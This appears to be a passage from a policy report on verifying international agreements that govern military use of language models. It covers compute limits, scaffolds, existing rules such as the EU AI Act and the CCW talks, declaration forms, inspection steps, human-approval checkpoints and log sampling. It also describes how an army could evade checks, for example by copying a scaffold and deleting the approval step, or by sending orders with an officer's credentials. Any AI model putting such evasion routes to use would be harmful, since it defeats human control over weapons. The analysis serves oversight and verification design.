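6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about a fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Even ten passes would stay below it.

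A limit low enough to rule out a Maven-type system would also cover ordinary models. Palantir's 2023 demonstration used language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, training a 20-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth of the draft's ceiling. Models that small might not do the job well, but many existing commercial models are good enough to retrieve and summarise reports. A government that banned them all would also take them away from hospitals, banks and schools.

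Strong scaffolds also make it harder to set a limit on a model, because the limit has to allow for what people will later build around it. In the six-step example, a model that succeeds 26% of the time alone might pass a safety test with a 50% limit, then exceed that limit when someone adds a good checker. Testers can use the best scaffolds they know, but they will not have an army's classified records or the scaffolds of two years from now. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one agent scaffold improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. If that gain held generally, which is doubtful, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with over 10²⁵.

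MIRI's draft agreement only partly covers military uses that leave a model's weights unchanged. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting", but its commentary on research restrictions includes better algorithms for running models. The coalition could therefore restrict research on a powerful new scaffold, but an army that connected an old model to a new database would not be doing AI research in any ordinary sense.

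Limiting a model's abilities also limits the scaffolds built on it, but this prevents a dangerous system only if the limit is below the ability that system needs. A limit might be low enough to prevent superintelligence, but it is too late to prevent systems that find records, write summaries and translate orders, because existing models can already do these things.

### What existing texts cover

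Governments have already written rules that cover things other than model weights, though not all of these rules are in force and none was designed to verify military use of language models.

The narrowest thing an agreement could cover is a set of weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule made sense as a way to stop a foreign army from getting its own copy of a leading American model, but it would have had little effect on the cases in this report. The Pentagon's use of Claude within the United States was not an export, open models were exempt, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude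 through accounts without receiving the weights.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. Its recitals state that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act gives companies that provide general-purpose models different duties from those that provide or use systems, whose duties depend largely on what the system is for. This is close to the distinction between a base model and a deployed system, so there is already a precedent for covering both in one legal text.

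The Act also lets a regulator consider a model's tools when assessing its risk. Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They include the model's size, its training computation, its number of users and "the tools it has access to". But the classification applies to the whole model. The same model may have a web search tool in one office and a weapons database in another, and the annex provides no way to classify the two installations differently.

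The distinction makes little difference for military use, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exemption therefore covers an army's system whether the army retrains the model or connects it unmodified to its databases. It applies only to systems, so a company that also sells the model to civilian customers keeps its duties for the model itself.

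Rules on autonomous weapons are based on what a weapon does. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials reviewing such a weapon would have to include any language model in it, whether or not anyone had changed the model's weights. But a system that only recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon system under this definition, and the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

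The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons use a similar test. The convention has 128 member states and already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

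This wording suits systems that get their abilities from connecting separate components, because a drone, an image model and a commercial language model could together meet the definition even if none of them met it alone. Under the draft, a system also still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters. So Scout AI's demonstration would probably qualify if its commander approved a plan once and the software then found and struck the vehicle. Maven would not qualify as long as people select each target.

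Governments agreed on a later version in September 2026. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reports that this version keeps the three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The United States and Russia opposed parts of the earlier wording, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the text is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

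Two of those deletions matter for verification. Traceability would help investigators establish whether a person, an image model or a language model had picked a target. Removing the reference to design and development makes it harder to argue that inspectors should see a system before an army uses it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it keeps the definition and affirms the need for human control.

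In November the convention's members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. Even a binding instrument would leave out much of the military use of language models, because the talks concern the decision to attack and most of the systems in this report influence what people know before they decide. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to a person, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all.

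MIRI's draft has almost the opposite coverage. It would apply to military data centres, although it allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Inspectors would look for prohibited training, but the draft would permit an army to use an old model to rank targets.

### Four definitions applied to four systems

The options for what an agreement could cover are easiest to compare with a simple example rule for each. Real rules would have exceptions.

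A weights rule requires every copy an army runs to match a declared commercial version. A model rule bans running any model that scores above a set limit on tests of dangerous abilities. A system rule requires an army to declare any language model it connects to military data, sensors or weapons. A use rule bans using AI to choose targets or to break into another country's networks.

The first two systems in the table are assumed to run unmodified models, but this may not be true of the real Maven or of the bids in the drone swarm contest.

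| | Weights rule | Model rule | System rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven-type system | Missed | Covered only if the model exceeds the limit | Covered | Covered if the model chooses targets, not if it summarises reports |
| Drone interface | Missed | Probably missed, since translating orders takes little ability | Covered | Covered if it chooses what to attack, not for searches |
| Commercial cyber agent | Missed | Covered if its hacking ability exceeds the limit | Missed if it runs through ordinary customer accounts | Covered |
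| Fine-tuned military model | Covered | Probably missed if the model is small | Covered once connected to military data | Missed if it only answers questions about doctrine |
| Harmless cases included | Compressed copies, an army hospital's radiology model | Civilian users of the same model | Canteen menus, bridge repairs | Authorised tests of a foreign ally's network |

The weights rule reliably covers only the fine-tuned model, which may be the least worrying of the four. It would prohibit a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about combat medicine but allow an unmodified model that ranks targets. The rule could encourage armies to leave the weights unchanged and put more of the military function into data and tools, where a weight inspection would not find it.

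The model rule is the only one that could keep a capability from everyone, but it would also harm civilians the most, because they use the same model. A limit on hacking ability, for example, would take a useful tool away from security firms that test their clients' networks. Governments might accept that loss for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but they are unlikely to accept it to slow down an army's administrative work.

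The use rule is closest to what people object to, and it still applies when an army replaces one model with another, but compliance is hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart explain that, to check whether anyone is using a model to make weapons, inspectors must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. Anyone can copy an open model, so inspectors can't know about every copy once a developer publishes the weights. Even when they know about a copy, how it was used can be hard to establish. Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran campaign differ, and the use rule would apply on some of them and perhaps not on others.

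The system rule covers the Maven-type system and the drone interface without depending on those disputed details. It would also apply to many harmless tools. If the Pentagon had to declare every agent that staff build on GenAI.mil, the few that matter would be hard to find. Negotiators could narrow the rule to systems that can recommend a target, send a task to a weapon or enter another network. That would exclude the canteen menus and most of the bridge planning. But it would bring back some of the arguments about function, since an army could describe a target list as a list of "objects of interest".

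None of the four is enough alone, but they can be combined. An agreement could limit the training of models more capable than any that exist today, require declarations of military systems with a few listed functions, and prohibit particular uses. Fingerprints would still be useful, because an army that declares a system has to identify the model in it, and inspectors need a way to detect an undeclared replacement.

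Negotiators would also have to decide when a declared system becomes a new one. They could not fingerprint the whole system, because Maven's records change with every new drone picture and the fingerprint would be out of date within seconds. A more practical declaration would list the model, the kinds of data it can read, the tools it can call and the actions that need a person's approval. In the bridge example, correcting Mill Bridge's rating would not require a new declaration, but letting the model send orders to armed drones would, even though the model's weights and fingerprint would stay the same.

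## Declaring and inspecting military AI deployments

If governments agreed to declare their military AI systems, each army would fill in something like a registration form for every deployment. No agreement requires one today. The example form below is for a version of the bridge-planning system that can also send drones to search roads.

| Item | Example entry | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
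| Base model | Name, version, fingerprint, any added weights | Hash the deployed copy |
| Data | Engineering records, drone video | Read the scaffold's settings |
| Tools | Route planner, drone tasking | Compare the list with the requests in the log |
| Authority over sensors and weapons | Unarmed drones only | Try to send a forbidden task |
| Approval points | An officer accepts every flight | Try to launch a drone without one |
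| Logs | Every request, approval and task, kept for five years | Open a random sample |
| Major changes | Notice within 14 days of a new tool, data category or authority | Compare the system with the last declaration |

Negotiators would have to choose how much detail to require. An army could probably declare "drone video" safely, but if it declared "calls intercepted at the northern headquarters", an enemy would learn that its calls were being intercepted and change its phones. Broad categories would reveal less, but an army that had declared "intelligence data" could connect a database of targets without amending its declaration. One compromise is to declare broad categories on paper and let inspectors see the detailed list on site.

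Governments would also need shared terms. The Pentagon has counted its "agents" without defining the word, and a register would be of little use if one army listed every agent and another listed only whole platforms. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper that Brazil submitted to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The paper is about using an engineering standard for robotics as a basis for confidence-building measures, steps such as exchanging information to reduce mistrust. The standard is an ontology, a set of defined terms and the relations between them, so it might help governments agree on terms.

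### An inspection in five steps

Inspectors would first draw deployments at random from the register and perhaps add a few that other evidence made suspicious. One deployment can have several sites. The officers who use the bridge planner may work hundreds of kilometres from the data centre that runs the model, and inspectors need access to both. They also need to arrive at short notice, because an administrator can change a settings file in minutes. If the army hands over a fingerprint of its software and settings every day, inspectors can at least see whether anything changed after they announced the visit.

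The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for protecting secrets at a site, known as managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. An AI inspection could borrow most of these rules, but not the one on logging off computers, because the inspectors would be there to examine the software on them.

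Next, operators demonstrate the system on an invented country with invented bridges, so that no real target or source appears on the screen. Inspectors should supply some of the test requests. The army could disconnect a tool it normally uses before the demonstration, so inspectors have to compare the fingerprints of the demonstration software and its settings with those of the version in daily use.

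The third step is to test permissions. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, makes the most useful proposal for this, although it is mainly about machines such as drones. Mittelsteadt would divide a drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume contain AI. The weapon controls go in a verification zone, and a checkpoint, a short program that inspectors can read in full, filters the instructions entering that zone. The checkpoint might accept coordinates from an AI system but accept an order to fire only from a person. With this design, inspectors would not need to read all of the drone's software. Many experts had assumed they would, because any unread part could hide an AI program that fires the weapon.

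This design suits language models well because inspectors could treat the model and most of the scaffold as a quarantine zone, so the army would not have to reveal the weights, prompts or retrieved records. In the road-search system, inspectors would use a test account to make the model request a flight that no officer had accepted, then a task for an armed drone. The checkpoint should block both requests. Inspectors would also have to trace every other connection to the drones, because a second route would make the checkpoint useless.

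Mittelsteadt accepts that current military systems may be too interconnected to divide this way, that checkpoints could slow them down and that openness increases the risk of cyberattack. Remote control is a further problem because a drone has to accept orders over a radio link, and if the scaffold holds the officer's password, the checkpoint cannot tell the officer's order from the model's. Mittelsteadt also suggests checking whether a machine contains AI chips, but this would miss a drone that takes orders from a model in a data centre.

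Sampling the logs helps with the password problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a group of scientists that wants to ban autonomous weapons, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warn that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous may take only a software switch. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that no such switch exists, so they propose checking after an attack that a human was in control. The state would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw, the commands given, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The record would also contain codes identifying the operator and the commander, perhaps from physical keys that each has to guard.

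A recorder called a "glass box", because everyone knows its hardware and software, would store only the time and a hash of the record. A second glass box on the weapon would note when the weapon fired, which must be after the order. A treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. If the state later opened a record to answer an allegation that a weapon had acted alone, the organisation could check the record against its hash.

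An army that keeps fingerprinted logs of a language model could also hash each field of a record separately. It could then show inspectors that an officer accepted drone task 4,127 at 14:02, eleven seconds after the task appeared, without revealing where the drone went. The delay is worth recording because a log full of approvals given within two seconds would suggest that nobody was reading the proposals.

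Such records are limited evidence of human judgment. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. They also say that, before giving approval, a commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or on processed data. Maven would almost certainly fail this test, because image models and other software prepare much of what its users see. A sealed record would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, but it could have shown investigators exactly what information the reviewers had.

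The last step is to resolve discrepancies. Suppose a sample contains 40 drone flights but only 38 approvals. There may be an innocent explanation, such as two approvals given by radio when the network was down. The army could show its radio log to a small technical panel that both sides trust, and the panel would report only whether the log accounts for the gap. An agreement must also specify what happens if the army refuses to explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, suggests presuming that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

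### Large data centres and small deployments

The RAND paper is the most thorough of these proposals, but it mainly covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It describes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon.

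Most of the military systems in this report are probably too small for that approach. Maven's nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network come to about 23,000 a second. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, a rough assumption, 23 chips could carry the average load. Even ten times as many would be far below the paper's threshold. The chips might sit in a large data centre that inspectors monitor, but Maven would then be a small part of the total, and the paper warns that sampling-based methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. It also notes that small models may be enough for narrow military uses.

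The paper says its first two layers, chip security features and data interception, might also work for small deployments. It describes whistleblowers and interviews as unreliable at that scale because a small deployment needs few people. This reasoning applies to a drone interface in one battalion, but not to Maven, which has over 100,000 users. An army could hide such a system's exact settings from most users, but it would struggle to hide that the system recommends targets.

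| Proposal | What it would check | Does it fit small deployed systems? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud and Altmann | Whether a person ordered each attack | Yes | Software that influences the decision without firing anything |
| Mittelsteadt | Whether AI can control a function such as firing | Yes, though designed for machines such as drones | Orders sent with a person's credentials, later changes |
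| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Models, data and code in large data centres | Mostly no | Systems that need few chips |

### How many deployments to inspect

Inspectors could not visit every deployment, so the value of an inspection programme depends partly on sampling. Suppose an army declares 200 deployments, 10 of them break the rules, and inspectors pick 20 at random. If every inspection of a rule-breaking deployment detects the breach, the chance of finding at least one is

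1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 66%

C(190, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 deployments from the 190 that comply, and C(200, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 from all 200.

| Deployments that break the rules | Deployments inspected | Breaches that an inspection detects | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 200 declared | 20 | All | 66% |
| 10 of the 200 declared | 20 | Half | 40% |
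| 2 of the 200 declared | 20 | All | 19% |
| 10 of the 200 declared | 51 | All | 95% |
| 10 that the army did not declare | All 200 | All | 0% |

If the same ten deployments kept breaking the rules, three yearly rounds of 20 fresh inspections would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. A fairly small inspection programme can therefore discourage an army from breaking the rules in many declared deployments, but it does little to discourage violations in only one or two.

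The last row is the most serious problem. Better inspections of declared systems give an army more reason to leave a prohibited system off the list. Nuclear safeguards designed around declared facilities, especially before the 1990s, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Other evidence exposed these weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before they produced a nuclear weapon.

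An undeclared scaffold would be much harder to find than an undeclared nuclear site, because it can run on servers the army already has and needs no special building or material. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. They also argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is difficult to conceal. That argument is stronger for a swarm of armed drones, which has to be flown, than for software that ranks targets, which an army could test in simulation, much as Scale AI proposes testing war plans overnight.

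### Changes after the inspectors leave

Software can change within an hour of being inspected, whereas a nuclear warhead will almost certainly still be a warhead days later. Mittelsteadt says that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term. If an army updates a system's tools and permissions every week, inspectors who come once a year see one of 52 versions. Agents built without code, such as those on GenAI.mil, can change even faster.

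Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a machine with a device that regularly hashes the machine's code and sends the result to an observer. Another proposal uses a sensor to measure the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they run code. The sensor would learn the machine's normal pattern and report deviations. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a similar method detected over 99% of malware inserted into systems. Neither device has to reveal the machine's code.

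These ideas work best for equipment whose software rarely changes. A language-model system often gets new prompts, security fixes and database connections, and each change to the hashed files would trigger an alert. If a system has 300 harmless updates a year and one that removes an approval step, inspectors would have to investigate 301 alerts to find it. They could reduce the number by hashing only the checkpoint and the list of permissions, which should change less often than the rest. Radiation sensors would also work poorly in a shared data centre, where the same servers may run many programs for other customers.

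Copying is harder to deal with. A scaffold is often a small set of files, so an administrator can copy the inspected system to another server in minutes and delete the approval step from the copy. The declared system still has the right fingerprint and passes every inspection. The copy can use the same open-weight model and, if someone gives it the passwords, the same military data.

An agreement could partly address this by focusing on weapons that are harder to copy than software, such as armed drones and missile launchers, which an army has in limited numbers. If each weapon has a registered glass box, a copied scaffold cannot use it without leaving a record. However, this covers only the last step, the use of the weapon. If a copied system recommends targets on a screen, the glass box's record would not show whether a target came from the system or from a person.

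Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who held that treaty inspectors should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. No inspection schedule could meet that standard if the violation is deleting an approval step, which takes minutes. The standard is more realistic for violations that take time to become useful, such as equipping hundreds of drones to attack without approval and training units to use them.

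### What governments have accepted

None of the main international commitments on military AI requires governments to declare deployed systems to other countries or let those countries inspect them.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials |
| REAIM summit document, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending, not the US or China | Human responsibility, testing, voluntary sharing of information |
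| Expert group's text on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Parties to the conventional weapons convention, by consensus | Human judgment and control, in a non-binding text |
| Convention's Review Conference, November 2026 | The same parties, by consensus | Two more years of work on an instrument |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is voluntary and covers military AI in general, including systems like Maven as well as autonomous weapons. It says that each state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind a military AI system. An army that followed this advice would already hold most of the information on the example form, but the declaration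 does not ask it to show that information to anyone abroad.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in the Netherlands in 2023. The document from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, encouraged countries to share information about their national oversight where consistent with their security. This is the closest of the five to a declaration, but each government decides what it can safely share, and the two countries with the leading AI companies did not sign.

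Talks on autonomous weapons have produced more text but have not led to inspections. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a July draft still contained the traceability requirement that governments dropped in September. The requirement could have supported a later demand for sealed logs. Turkey's delegate says in a United Nations transcript that the adopted text's references to human control create no new legal standards and should not lead to a binding instrument.

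In November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Anews also reports that procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention, which suggests that it is unlikely to supervise software soon.

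The US-China dialogue includes the two countries that matter most for leading AI models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to create it, with the next exchange to follow by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel for incidents as part of the same deal. Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

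Accounts of what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's version comes close to limiting a specific function, but neither account defines a major action or mentions any way to check compliance. The two governments may not have the same commitment in mind.

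### Secrecy and smaller bargains

Governments have good reason to resist inspections. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side can exploit. An inspector who tests permissions learns where the checkpoint is and how long it waits for an officer to respond. An enemy could use that information to jam the link or attack faster than the officer can react.

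Inspections can expose military secrets even with better technology. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that hiding sensitive information leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI analysis also lets inspectors infer more from harmless-looking data. For example, the times of 10,000 logged approvals could reveal when a headquarters changes shifts, even if every target were removed from the logs. An army could reduce this risk by rounding the times or releasing the logs a year late, but the delay would keep inspectors from learning of a violation until long after it mattered.

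Military advantage is a separate obstacle. An army that expects its enemy to use fast, autonomous software may not want to wait for human approval, and its fear of being slower grows if it cannot check what the enemy is doing. Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if the prohibited uses are clear and other countries can verify compliance.

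Notifications require governments to disclose much less than inspections do. A government could tell others when it gives an AI system authority over a new class of weapon, without describing the software. War on the Rocks describes a bargain based on warning as weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful, because it can reduce the harm caused by surprise without limiting development. A false notification would be hard to expose, but even an unverified one gives other governments a specific statement to compare with later evidence.

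An incident channel requires even less trust. In the road-search example, suppose the model confuses Mill Bridge with a bridge of the same name across the border and sends two drones there. The neighbouring army may think an attack has begun. A call to identify the drones and explain that they are unarmed could prevent it from responding with force, if it believes the call. The channel is useful because both governments usually want to avoid an accidental war, but it would not stop a deliberate violation.

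Limits on specific functions are the most ambitious of these options. The easiest limit to accept might be a rule that no language model may release a weapon without a person's order. The US government already says that people select every target and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. A government could adopt the rule and keep its retrieval software and planning agents, and inspectors would need to see only the weapon's checkpoint and the sealed records of its use. A government accused of an autonomous attack would have its own reason to open a record, since it might be the only convincing proof that a person gave the order.
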